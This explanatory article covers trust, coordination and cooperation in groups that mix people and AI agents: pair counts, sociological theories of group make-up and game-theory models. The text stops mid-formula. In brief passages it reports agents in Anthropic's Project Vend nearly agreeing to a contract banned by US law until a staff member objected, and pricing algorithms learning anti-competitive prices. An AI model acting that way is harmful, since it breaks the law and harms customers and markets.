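# Human-human, human-agent and agent-agent interactions in mixed groups and their effects on trust and coordination

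## Mixed groups and the three kinds of interaction in them

A mixed group contains at least one human and at least one artificial agent, which is a software participant that chooses its own actions. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and sociologists study these groups to learn how well people and software work together and how each changes the other.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small example, a shop that three agents ran in the AI company's San Francisco office. "Claudius" kept the shop, "Seymour Cash" acted as its chief executive, and "Clothius" made T-shirts and other branded goods. Staff were the customers, and people stacked the shelves. A product engineer once asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until a second staff member told them that the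 Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan.

The engineer's request was a human-agent interaction. Claudius and Seymour Cash had their own chat channel for discussing business, which allowed agent-agent interaction. The two staff members were colleagues who could talk to each other, so human-human interaction was also possible.

Mixed groups sometimes do better than all-human groups and sometimes worse. People may think or feel differently about machines than about people (the attitude explanation), or agents may act differently from people (the behaviour explanation). The difference may also come from the group's make-up, who is connected to whom and what members can observe (the structure explanation). These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice because replacing a person with an agent tends to change attitudes, behaviour and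 structure at once.

### What counts as an agent

The broadest definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts in it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, also requires the software to influence other participants and respond to their influence, so it excludes recommender systems and traffic-light controls. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) counts recommender systems as agents. The narrower definition is more useful for studying groups, because a recommender system shapes what members see without being a member.

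Agents also differ in where their behaviour comes from. A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "contribute everything in every round". Most of the bots that maintain Wikipedia are scripted and use simple text patterns and rules of thumb.

A trained policy is a rule that software learns by trial and error, without a person writing it. The software adjusts what it does in each situation according to the reward that follows. In simulations that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, pricing algorithms of this kind learned to set anti-competitive prices without communicating.

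A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions, and its designers steer the model mostly through written instructions and access to tools. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats these agents as a third paradigm, after hard-coded rules and learned policies. They are also less predictable than earlier software, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as more like humans than computers in this respect.

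Findings about one kind of agent don't necessarily apply to another, and much of the older evidence concerns scripted bots. A researcher who puts a scripted bot in a group knows its rule in advance, so any surprising results must come from the humans or from the group's structure. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, and a later model may respond differently again.

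### Coordination, cooperation and trust

Coordination means making a choice that fits with other people's when everyone gains from the fit. This can involve making the same choice, as when drivers all keep to the right, or different choices, as when drivers split between two roads to avoid a jam.

Cooperation means giving up time, effort or other resources to benefit others or the group, as a flatmate does by cleaning a shared kitchen. Yasseri and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any action that supports a joint outcome, including coordination. The narrower sense separates cooperation problems from coordination problems, which need different remedies. When drivers coordinate by all keeping to the right, none of them gains by switching sides, but the flatmate is tempted every week to leave the cleaning to someone else.

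Researchers often study that temptation with the public goods game. Suppose four players each hold 10 coins and decide privately how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 coins. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But if one player keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and each contributor ends with 15. Each coin put in the pot returns only half a coin to the person who contributed it, so that person loses half a coin while the group as a whole gains one.

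The prisoner's dilemma is the same conflict between two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a single anonymous round, a player who wants only to maximise earnings will defect. Real people often cooperate anyway, which Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute to norms of reciprocity, fairness and honesty. One of the main questions in experiments on mixed groups is whether people apply those norms to machines.

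Trust is the willingness to depend on another. For example, a flight crew trusts an agent if the crew diverts to the airport the agent suggests without checking the alternatives. Some researchers measure trust with questionnaires and others by behaviour, such as how often people accept an agent's advice. The two measures can give different results. Someone may rate an agent poorly and still follow its advice because checking takes too long. More trust is not always better. Yasseri and colleagues describe both automation bias, in which people trust a machine's recommendations too much, and algorithm aversion, in which they discount its advice after seeing a few errors.

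### Counting the pairs

How many interactions of each type a group can have depends on its make-up, and the count is simple. Take h humans and a agents. Each human can pair with h − 1 other humans, and multiplying by h counts every pair twice, so there are h(h − 1)/2 human-human pairs. By the same reasoning there are a(a − 1)/2 agent-agent pairs. Each human can pair with each agent, which gives h × a human-agent pairs. A team of four always has six pairs in total:

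| Team of four | Human-human | Human-agent | Agent-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 humans | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 1 agent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 2 agents | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 human, 3 agents | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 agents | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For a given group size, the number of human-agent pairs is highest when there are as many humans as agents. A group with only one human has no human-human pairs, so it can't be used to study how people in mixed groups treat each other.

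Each human in a four-member team has one agent partner if the team includes one agent, two if it includes two, and three if it includes three. Replacing a human with an agent in the evenly split team reduces the number of human-agent pairs from four to three, even though the remaining human now interacts only with agents.

The table also shows why teams are hard to compare. Replacing a person with a second agent removes two of the three human-human pairs and adds a human-agent pair and the team's first agent-agent pair. If the second team does worse, the cause could be any of these changes or the loss of that person's skills.

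Larger groups allow cleaner comparisons. The route-choice experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used 20-seat rooms, with GPT language-model agents in 5, 10 or 15 seats and people in the rest. Each room has 190 pairs. With 5 agents, 105 pairs are human-human, 75 are human-agent and 10 are agent-agent. With 10 agents the numbers are 45, 100 and 45, and with 15 agents they are 10, 75 and 105. The rooms with 5 and 15 agents therefore have the same number of human-agent pairs and differ only in the numbers of the other two types.

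In a very large group, the proportions of the three types of interaction depend almost entirely on the fraction of members who are agents. If that fraction is s, the proportions are close to (1 − s)² for human-human, 2s(1 − s) for human-agent and s² for agent-agent interactions.

### From possible pairs to actual contacts

These formulas give the number of possible pairs, but which pairs actually interact depends on the network and the rules. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a survey of team experiments, distinguishes several communication structures. In a "star", everyone communicates freely with everyone else, so two humans and two agents can use all six of their pairs. In a "hub-and-wheel", messages pass through one central member, which leaves only three pairs. With a human at the centre, these are one human-human pair and two human-agent pairs. With an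 agent at the centre, they are two human-agent pairs and one agent-agent pair, and the two humans have no direct contact. Both cases have the same members and the same share of agents, and differ only in arrangement, meaning how a fixed set of humans and agents is divided into subgroups or placed in a network.

Members may also leave an open channel unused. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) studied all-agent programming teams in which every agent had a tool for messaging any other running agent. In one set-up, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead agent. Workers sent each other less than one message per task, even when instructed to collaborate.

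Code review on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software, includes all three kinds of interaction. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations by who had written the code and who commented first. About 41.9% were human-human, 57.7% human-agent and 0.3% agent-agent. In 872 of the 928 agent-agent conversations, an agent was reviewing its own code, so only 56 were between different agents. Of the reviews that agents opened, 85–87% ended after the first comment, so many of the human-agent conversations were a single comment with no reply.

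Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found what looks like a quite different pattern on GitHub. Of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents, about 61% received no review. Of those that did, 59% had only agents as reviewers and 10% had only humans. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhong and colleagues chose projects where agents did a lot of reviewing and counted every conversation attached to specific lines of code, and most of that code was written by humans. Duma and colleagues looked only at code from agents and recorded who had reviewed each proposal. Neither study measured the overall share of agent-agent interaction on GitHub, and it isn't clear that such a number would mean much.

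The direction of interactions also matters. On Twitter, according to figures that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, 76% of interactions were human-human, 19% went from bots to humans, 3% from humans to bots and 2% between bots. The apparent source is *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), an analysis of nearly 4 million posts about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. Random pairing would produce about the same totals if 13% of accounts were bots, which is within the review's estimate of 9–15% for Twitter as a whole, though the match could be a coincidence. However, random pairing would split the mixed contacts evenly, at about 11% each way, whereas bots approached people about six times as often as people approached bots.

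### Three ways in which machines change a group

Tsvetkova and colleagues name three differences between mixed groups and all-human ones. They call them first-, second- and third-order differences.

The most direct difference is that machines act differently from people. Suppose three people contribute everything in the public goods game above, and a bot that never contributes secretly takes the fourth seat. Each person now ends with 15 coins instead of 20, although none of them has changed their behaviour or knows that a bot is present.

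The second-order difference is that people act differently towards machines than towards other people. They may cooperate with a partner they believe to be human and defect against the same partner once they learn it is a bot. A partner's label is what participants are told about it, whether or not that is true. Tsvetkova and colleagues also count agent-agent interaction as a second-order difference, because an all-human group has none.

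At the third order, people act differently towards each other because machines are present. Someone who has just played with a selfish bot may give less to the next human partner, an effect known as spillover. The review describes a related case in online auctions, where inexperienced bidders who lose to "sniping" algorithms, which bid at the last moment, become less likely to return to any auction, so human sellers lose bidders too.

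Sorting effects this way helps distinguish the three explanations, though the match is imperfect. An effect that appears when nobody knows about the machine supports the behaviour explanation. One that appears when the partner's label changes but its behaviour doesn't supports the attitude explanation. Structure affects how much opportunity each effect has to occur, since a selfish bot can directly exploit only the people it meets, and spillover between humans requires at least two of them in the group. Hiding the machines is also an imperfect test. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that merely suspecting a machine can change how people behave, so participants who wonder whether a partner is real may already be treating everyone differently.

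### Which teams researchers have studied

For most of these questions a researcher needs groups with several humans, several agents or both. Experiments on human-AI teams have seldom used them. Hughes and Habli found 53 papers reporting 54 experiments. Four of the experiments used two different make-ups, which brings the total to 58. Grouping those by the interaction types they allow gives this picture:

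| Make-up | Number | Interaction types possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 human, 1 agent | 34 | human-agent |
| Several humans, 1 agent | 15 | human-human, human-agent |
| 1 human, several agents | 9 | human-agent, agent-agent |
| Several humans, several agents | 0 | all three |

Of the 58 team make-ups, 49 had a single agent, and none allowed all three types of interaction. None had two humans and two agents, the obvious team in which to look for a faultline, a perceived split between humans and agents. The four experiments that compared one human and two agents with two humans and one agent are probably the most informative in the set, since they at least varied the mix while keeping the team's size fixed.

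It is also unclear whether all 54 studies involved teams. In the largest cluster, of 18 studies, an agent made a recommendation and a human made the final decision. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why such an agent is more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded if a team required members with unique capabilities who see the AI as a teammate.

Hughes and Habli's survey searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 with a phrase like "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. It probably missed many network experiments by economists and sociologists, which often place many bots among many people but mostly use other terms. Newer work has also begun to fill the gap. Besides the route-choice rooms, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of language-model agents in groups that had to settle on shared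 descriptions. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, put several students and several language-model agents into the same ethics discussion, with another agent as moderator. All three types of interaction were possible, but after an opening phase in which anyone could speak, participants spoke one at a time.

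## Why the make-up of a group can matter when nobody's attitude changes

Suppose a company finds that its teams of two people and two agents do worse than its teams of four people. If attitudes cause the gap, it should shrink when nobody can tell which members are agents, and an all-human team should do worse when two of its members are falsely labelled as AI. If the agents' behaviour causes it, hiding which members are agents should make little difference, but agents that act like people should close the gap. If the team's structure causes it, the same four members, with the same labels and habits, should do better or worse depending on who works with whom and what each can see.

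More than one of these causes can affect the same team. Structure is probably the least intuitive of the three, and the classic arguments for it come from three works published between 1977 and 1998. Those works are all about people, so their arguments may not hold for software.

### Blau on rates of contact

Peter Blau's book *Inequality and Heterogeneity* (1977) rests on simple arithmetic. Every friendship between a member of group A and a member of group B counts once for each group, so both groups have the same total number of cross-group friendships. The smaller group therefore has more of them per person, whatever anyone's preferences. In a town of 90 As and 10 Bs with 30 cross-group friendships, Bs have an average of three each and As have an average of one third.

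The same holds for agents. In the 20-seat route-choice rooms with 5 agents, agents made up 5 of each person's 19 possible partners (26%), while people made up 15 of each agent's 19 (79%).

American marriages fit the pattern. *Theories of Ego Network Homogeneity* (Lizardo and Jilbert, 2023), a textbook chapter, reports that 58% of American Indians had a spouse of a different race in 2013, against 7% of white people. *Heterogeneity and Intermarriage* (Blau, Blum and Schwartz, 1982) used 1970 census data from the 125 largest American metropolitan areas to test this prediction and a stronger one, that places with a more even mix of groups have more intermarriage overall. The second prediction is stronger because arithmetic fixes only the ratio between the two groups' rates. The town above could have 3 cross-group friendships or 300, and the average B would still have nine times as many as the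 average A. Predicting the total requires assuming that people mostly befriend whoever they happen to meet.

That assumption gets weaker as populations grow. Siwei Cheng and Yu Xie studied 4,745 US high school students and found that those in larger schools were less likely to form interracial friendships (University of Michigan, *The bigger the group, the smaller the chance of interracial friendship*, 2013). This is probably because students with more people to choose from can more easily find the friends they prefer. People can't choose this way when an experimenter assigns their partners, but they have many options on an online platform with thousands of users.

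Blau also expected contact to soften attitudes. Tolbert, Graham and Andrews (1999) infer in *Group Gender Composition and Work Group Relations* that as a minority grows, members of the majority meet it more often and should lose some of their prejudices, at least if they can't easily leave. Members of the minority meet the majority less often, so their opinion of it may get worse. Hubert Blalock, who studied white Americans' discrimination against Black Americans, had argued nearly the opposite in 1967. He reasoned that the majority sees a growing minority as a growing threat to its jobs and power, and so becomes more hostile. Applied to agents, the two theories disagree about whether adding more agents to an office makes people friendlier to them.

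### Kanter on tokens

In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, Rosabeth Kanter (1977) argued that a group's proportions change how its members see each other. She drew on a field study of a large industrial corporation where men dominated the sales force. She distinguished four kinds of group: uniform, skewed (roughly 85 to 15), tilted and balanced. Her theory is mostly about skewed groups, in which a few "tokens" work among many "dominants".

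Tokens stand out, so everyone watches them and they feel pressure to perform. Their presence also makes the dominants more aware of what the dominants have in common, so they exaggerate their differences from the tokens and draw closer together. And because there are so few tokens to learn from, the dominants stereotype them, which confines them to a narrow role. On this account, a woman who is a token among men would have a different working life in a balanced team, even if neither she nor the men had arrived with different views.

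In *Sex Effects or Structural Effects?*, Izraeli (1983) tested the theory on union committees in Israeli factories. The study compared 18 skewed committees, on which women held at most 20% of the seats, with 7 balanced ones, on which they held 41–60%. Members were asked whether men or women were better at five skills, such as standing up to pressure. A score of +1 meant that a member thought men were better at all five, and −1 that a member thought women were. Women averaged 0.23 on the skewed committees and −0.09 on the balanced ones. Men favoured men on both kinds of committee, averaging 0.47 and 0.52.

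Proportions seem to have affected only women's answers. The respondent's sex explained 19.4% of the variation in scores, and the type of committee explained 5.8%. But women also made up 75% of the workforce in the factories with balanced committees and 38% in those with skewed ones, so the women may have formed their views on the shop floor rather than on the committees. In *Tokens in the Tower*, Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006) tested the theory on men and women in universities and found only a limited effect of proportions.

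Critics often say that Kanter focused on numbers and ignored status. Zimmer's critique, *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, concerns the limits of this kind of gender-neutral theory, including the hope that women's position will improve once there are enough of them. Tolbert and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that men in nursing, librarianship, primary teaching and social work often rise to senior posts with help from male supervisors, a pattern known as the "glass escalator". If only numbers mattered, these men should fare like women in mostly male jobs.

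Status also makes Kanter's theory hard to apply when the token is an agent. Depending on the task, people may see an agent as a junior assistant or as the team's best analyst, and the theory gives no way to tell these cases apart. Half of the theory also concerns what tokens feel, which has no obvious counterpart in a scripted bot. The half about dominants carries over more easily, since three people who share a team with one agent may well draw closer together.

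In Kanter's account, structure also affects attitudes. A change in the relative numbers of each kind of member changes how members perceive one another, which then changes how they behave. Evidence that people in mixed groups dislike their agents therefore doesn't rule out a structural cause, because the group's make-up may have produced the dislike.

### Lau and Murnighan on faultlines

In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan, who studied work teams, argued that what matters is how members' traits line up. Consider two teams of four:

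- Team 1 has two young female accountants and two older male engineers.
- Team 2 has a young female accountant, a young male engineer, an older female engineer and an older male accountant.

Both teams are half young, half female and half accountants, so they look the same if you only count how many members have each trait. In Team 1, all three traits divide the members into the same two halves. In Team 2, every pair of members has exactly one trait in common, so no split stands out. Lau and Murnighan expected trouble in teams like Team 1. Members notice two camps, especially when the task touches on a difference between them. They then talk mostly within their camp, and a disagreement between two people grows to involve both camps.

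*Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) presents a computer model of the argument. The simulated members influence those they like, reject the opinions of those they dislike, and tend to like similar members and dislike different ones. Strong faultlines damaged cohesion even when opinions were unrelated to demographic traits at the start, a condition Lau and Murnighan had not assumed. Every simulated member follows the same rules, so the damage comes from how the traits are aligned. But because those rules include a dislike of difference, the model doesn't show that a faultline would hurt a team whose members are indifferent to it.

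Early findings on real teams were inconsistent. Few researchers studied natural work groups, where people differ in many ways at once and faultlines are hard to calculate. Faultlines should be easier to calculate in mixed groups, because the split between humans and agents is known in advance. This split often coincides with differences in speed, working hours and writing style, which probably makes it a strong faultline by default. A manager could weaken it by pairing each agent with a person and giving each pair its own part of the job.

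*Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* (Prada, Homan and van Kleef, 2024) argues that trusting a team is more than trusting its members individually, since it also depends on factors such as cohesion, how the team divides tasks and how it makes decisions. Most studies measure whether people trust the agent, but a study that measures only that could miss a loss of trust in the team.

### An invented example

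The simplest structural effect needs no tokens or camps. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that human-human interactions succeed 80% of the time, human-agent interactions 60% and agent-agent interactions 40%. Two groups have these same rates but different mixes of interactions:

| | Human-human | Human-agent | Agent-agent | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
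| Mostly human group | 0.5 of interactions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Mostly agent group | 0.1 of interactions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The mostly human group scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the mostly agent group scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. Each member behaves the same way in both groups. Human-agent interactions are equally common and successful in both, so a researcher who watched only those would find no difference.

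Differences between humans and agents, rather than the group's structure, could also explain these results. The rate of 0.6 is exactly halfway between 0.8 and 0.4, so we get the same results if we give each human 0.4 points and each agent 0.2, then add the points of the two parties to each interaction. On that reading, the mostly agent group does worse because it has more of the weaker members, which is closer to the behaviour explanation. Changing who meets whom would then make no difference, as long as everyone kept the same number of interactions.

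Who is paired with whom affects a group's average success rate when the human-agent rate is not halfway between the human-human and agent-agent rates. Suppose pairs of people succeed 80% of the time, pairs of agents 40%, and mixed pairs 90% because people and agents complement each other. In a large group that is half agents, random pairing gives an average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.75. With the same members and the same three rates, the average is 0.60 if people deal only with people and agents only with agents.

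Overall success can also rise and then fall as the share of agents grows. If members of a large group are paired at random and a share s of them are agents, overall success is 0.8(1 − s)² + 0.9 × 2s(1 − s) + 0.4s² = 0.8 + 0.2s − 0.6s². Success is 0.80 with no agents, peaks at about 0.82 when one member in six is an agent, and falls to 0.40 when all are. If the rate for each type of pair is fixed, this inverted U appears whenever the human-agent rate is higher than the other two.

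The weak point is the assumption that the rates stay fixed. Kanter and Blalock both give reasons why they might change, and spillover could change them too. If the human-agent rate drops to 0.5 in the mostly agent group because outnumbered people stop explaining themselves, that group scores 0.48, which is 0.20 below the mostly human group. The mix accounts for 0.16 of the gap and the changed rate for 0.04. Researchers can separate the two effects only if they record success for each interaction type, not just for the team. Some group results also aren't averages of pair results, since one failed handover can make a whole project fail.

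### Experiments that separate the explanations

If a researcher hides which members are agents and the mixed group still differs from an all-human one, attitudes to known machines can't be the reason, although people who suspect a bot may behave differently. Hiding the agents doesn't separate the effects of their behaviour from those of the group's structure, because adding three hidden bots adds three members who act differently and also changes who meets whom. Bots that replay choices recorded from earlier human players would remove most of the difference in behaviour, but they can't respond to what the people around them do.

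Comparing separate experiments is a poor way to judge how secrecy about bots affects cooperation; it is better to vary secrecy within one experiment. Tsvetkova and colleagues review several experiments on cooperation. A few hidden cooperative bots raised cooperation in one network, while groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups in another. When participants knew that bots were present but not which players they were, cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours and not significantly in the network as a whole. In yet another experiment, hidden, well-spread bots also failed to raise cooperation, so these results don't show that disclosure removes the effect.

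Changing only the label is the most direct test of attitudes. It works best with a scripted bot that ignores what the participant does, because a language-model agent may answer a colder message more coldly, and then the partner's behaviour differs along with the label.

Even when only a partner's label changes, a difference in cooperation can have several causes. Someone may cooperate less with a "bot" because they dislike it, because they expect it not to return the favour, or because nobody seems to lose money when a bot does. In a larger group, relabelling one of three partners also changes how many agents the participant believes are in the group, so a token effect (a response to there being only one or a few of a kind in the group) could be mistaken for an attitude to machines.

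To test the effect of structure, a researcher can keep the members and labels the same and change only the arrangement, for example by spreading four agents through a network instead of putting them side by side. A difference in results then comes from the arrangement, but the experiment does not show how much of it came about through changes in attitudes or behaviour. People next to several agents learn more about agents and may come to like them more or less, and agents that adapt may act differently depending on their neighbours.

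A researcher can also change only what members see, such as whether people can observe each other's choices or only those of the agents. This tests one part of the group's structure without changing the network. However, more information both lets people copy each other and gives them evidence about whom to trust. If members aren't labelled, it may also reveal which of them are agents, for example when a player answers in exactly two seconds every round.

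The obvious remedy is to vary both disclosure and arrangement in the same experiment. A researcher can then compare clustered and spread-out networks, with agents either hidden or disclosed, to check whether arrangement still matters when nobody knows who the agents are. This takes four conditions instead of two, and each group counts as roughly one observation because its members influence each other.

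### Mixed groups as networks

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, describe the structure explanation in terms of networks. A mixed group has different kinds of members and different kinds of links between them. Agents can send each other a lot of information quickly and with almost no loss. People read slowly, and some meaning is lost between a person's request and a model's interpretation of it. A group can therefore look evenly connected when its agents are in practice much more closely connected to each other than to the people.

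For any division of a group into two parts, one can add up how much information the links between the parts can carry and divide that by the size of the smaller part. The division with the lowest ratio is the group's bottleneck, and that ratio is roughly the network's conductance. An established result in information theory is that the time needed to compute a shared answer scales inversely with conductance, so halving the conductance about doubles the time. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that links between people and agents typically have the lowest capacity and the most noise. They conjecture that the bottleneck limits what a mixed group can achieve.

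If ten agents write 200 proposals an hour and the one person who must approve them can read only 15, faster agents won't get more of them approved. That part of the conjecture is convincing for work that needs joint agreement, but less so for work that a group can divide into independent pieces, because little has to pass between agents and people. Hemmatian and colleagues also suggest that repeated messages between agents and people may be worth keeping because they catch errors, although designers can often cut them between agents without harm.

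Hemmatian and colleagues claim that a few well-placed agents help a group and too many harm it. As evidence of the benefit, they cite experiments such as one in which simple bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate. They base the claim of harm on a 2026 review of human-AI teams, according to which people in the minority lose trust and shared understanding, and performance drops. These results may not belong to the same curve, since the tasks and the kinds of agent differ, and Hemmatian and colleagues list varying the agent share among the tests that researchers should run. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* did vary it and found a non-monotonic effect on shared descriptions. Even a clear inverted U wouldn't show that people's trust had changed, since the invented example produces one with fixed rates.

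Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that a mixed group is "not a weighted average of the humans and machines that compose it". The invented example is consistent with this, since it averages interactions rather than members and allows a mixed group to do better than both an all-human and an all-agent one. They also cite a study of people and AI creating together over many rounds, which is harder to explain with any fixed average. The all-agent groups produced more diverse work at first, but the mixed groups overtook them over time.

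Much of the rest is conjecture, as they say themselves. They list eleven structures that are typical of mixed groups and mark the predicted effects of five as conjectures:

- An agent at the centre of a network speeds up agreement but risks settling too early on a hard problem, compared with a human at the centre.
- One person who directs many agents becomes a bottleneck for checking their work.
- A person who controls what goes into and out of a cluster of agents limits the flow of ideas, while one who checks its output limits the spread of errors.
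- An agent that links separate groups of people spreads information faster but distorts it and makes the groups more alike.
- An agent that passes difficult cases to people leaves them with the hardest decisions, and sends the wrong cases if it misjudges its own confidence.

The bottleneck conjecture is among the easier ones to test. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest limiting the length of messages between people and agents, or adding noise to them, while leaving the rest of the group unchanged. If the conjecture is right, the group should perform worse, and the same change to messages between agents should harm performance much less.

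## Mathematical models of cooperation and trust in mixed populations

The invented example kept every success rate fixed, but real people change what they do when they see what works for others. Evolutionary game theory models that process. Biologists developed it to explain how traits spread through animal populations, and social scientists now apply it to human habits. Members of a simulated population play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, compare their earnings and tend to copy whoever is doing better. To study a mixed population, researchers add agents that follow a fixed rule and see how everyone else adapts.

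The "people" in these models are also software, and they have no feelings about machines unless the modeller adds them. The models are therefore mostly relevant to the explanations based on behaviour and structure.

### The imitation rule

In many of these models, a person A looks at a randomly chosen member B. If their earnings are f_A and f_B, A adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

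The intensity of selection, β, sets how much earnings affect whether one person copies another. If B earns one point more than A, A copies B 52% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. If B earns one point less, the figures are 48% and less than 1%. People therefore mostly pick up the behaviour they see most often when selection is weak (low β), but copy those who earn more when it is strong (high β).

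### How agents change the payoffs

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) studies a population of people who play this game with each other and with agents. "Samaritan" agents help everyone, while "discriminatory" agents help only people who cooperate.

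Suppose that a fraction q of each person's encounters are with agents, and that a fraction x of the people cooperate. The average earnings per encounter are then:

| | Person who cooperates | Person who defects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents help everyone | qb + (1 − q)xb − c | qb + (1 − q)xb | −c |
| Agents help only cooperators | qb + (1 − q)xb − c | (1 − q)xb | qb − c |

Agents that help everyone raise the payoffs of cooperators and defectors equally, so defectors still do better by c, the cost of cooperating, however many agents there are. If agents help only cooperators, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is qb − c, where q is the share of encounters that are with agents and b is the benefit of being helped. Cooperators then do better when q is greater than c/b. If b is 4 and c is 1, the threshold is 25% of encounters. It doesn't depend on x, the share of people who cooperate.

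Whether cooperation is worthwhile for a person depends on q, the share of their encounters that are with agents, so the population's share of agents isn't enough to determine it. If agents account for 20% of people's encounters and are spread evenly, cooperation is worthwhile for nobody. If instead half of the people meet agents 40% of the time and the other half never do, it is worthwhile for the first half. Concentrating the agents can also have the opposite effect. When the overall figure is 30%, an even spread makes cooperation worthwhile for everyone, but a split of 50% and 10% makes it worthwhile for only half.

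One of the threshold's two strong assumptions is that agents always know who is a cooperator. If they misjudge one person in ten, the gap falls to 0.8qb − c and the threshold rises from 25% to about 31%.

The result also assumes that each person treats all partners alike. Someone who can tell agents from people does best by cooperating with the agents, which cooperate in return, and defecting against the people. Agents could prevent this by judging people on their reputation for how they treat other people, a possibility Booker and colleagues mention. Otherwise the result holds only if people can't identify the agents.

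### When people copy agents

In Booker and colleagues' model, agents that help everyone can promote cooperation when people can copy them, even though they look useless on payoffs alone. Because the agents always cooperate, a defector who imitates one learns to cooperate, and no one learns defection from them.

For a very large population in which everyone meets everyone, their equations imply that all people end up cooperating once the share of always-helping agents exceeds 1 − e^(−βc). (The paper's own simplified formula is different, but it doesn't follow from the general one.) With c = 1, that share is about 10% when β is 0.1, 63% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5. The same equations give the long-run percentage of people who cooperate when b is 4 and c is 1:

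| Agents | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of members, help everyone | 100% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 30% of members, help everyone | 100% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 20% of members, help only cooperators | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% of members, help only cooperators | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If people never copied agents, every value in the first two rows would be zero. Copying does not affect the last two rows, because a discriminatory agent acts toward each person the way that person acts, so anyone who copied it would not change their behaviour.

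Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in calculations for a population of 100 people, where chance matters more. Always-helping agents produced more cooperation under weak selection, even when there were fewer of them, while discriminatory agents did better under strong selection. In simulations on two kinds of network, always-helping agents worked well when selection was weak but barely prevented universal defection when it was strong.

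In this model, people's attitudes to machines can only affect how they copy others. Booker and colleagues let people use a different β when the role model is an agent, but this is an awkward way to represent distrust. A person with a low β ignores what the agent earns, which makes them more likely to copy a poorly paid Samaritan, whereas distrust should make them less likely to.

### Agents that match a person's contribution

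In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Each played in groups of five, where agents replaced some of the other four members. Players who earned more passed on their strategy more often, and players never copied agents.

Agents that always contributed had no effect on the players' willingness to contribute, so total contributions rose only because of what the agents added. When each player controlled the agents in its own group, players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute, since the agents paid for their own contributions. Only agents that copied the player's choice led players to cooperate more.

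The four-player game described earlier shows why. Each coin a player contributes returns only half a coin to that player. If one of the other three members is an agent that matches the contribution, its coin returns another half, and the player breaks even. With two such agents, the player gets back one and a half coins for each coin contributed.

Suppose a player has k partners, a fraction ρ of whom are agents that mimic the player, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by r. Contributing pays when r is at least (k + 1)/(ρk + 1). In a group of five, the multiplier has to be at least 5 with no mimics, 2.5 with one and about 1.7 with two.

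This works partly because Hintze and Adami count only one player's score in each game, and the agents mirror that player. In a real group where one person contributes and another doesn't, an agent can't match both. It would have to match one of them or contribute something in between, and either would weaken the incentive. The agents must also know before the round ends what a player will do.

*The art of compensation*, a 2024 modelling study by Terrucha and colleagues, suggests that generous agents can do harm. In the model, players can avoid a shared loss if they contribute enough between them. When the risk of the loss was high, replacing players with highly cooperative agents threatened cooperation among those who could still adapt. This is probably because the agents contributed so much that the others could stop contributing.

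### What networks change

In all the models so far except Booker and colleagues' networks, anyone can meet anyone. On a network, people play only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and help each other.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, worked out what this does to the threshold. In their basic model every member has k neighbours, agents occupy random places, and people copy only other people. Agents that reward cooperators and give defectors nothing make cooperation more common than defection when their share of the places exceeds

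((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

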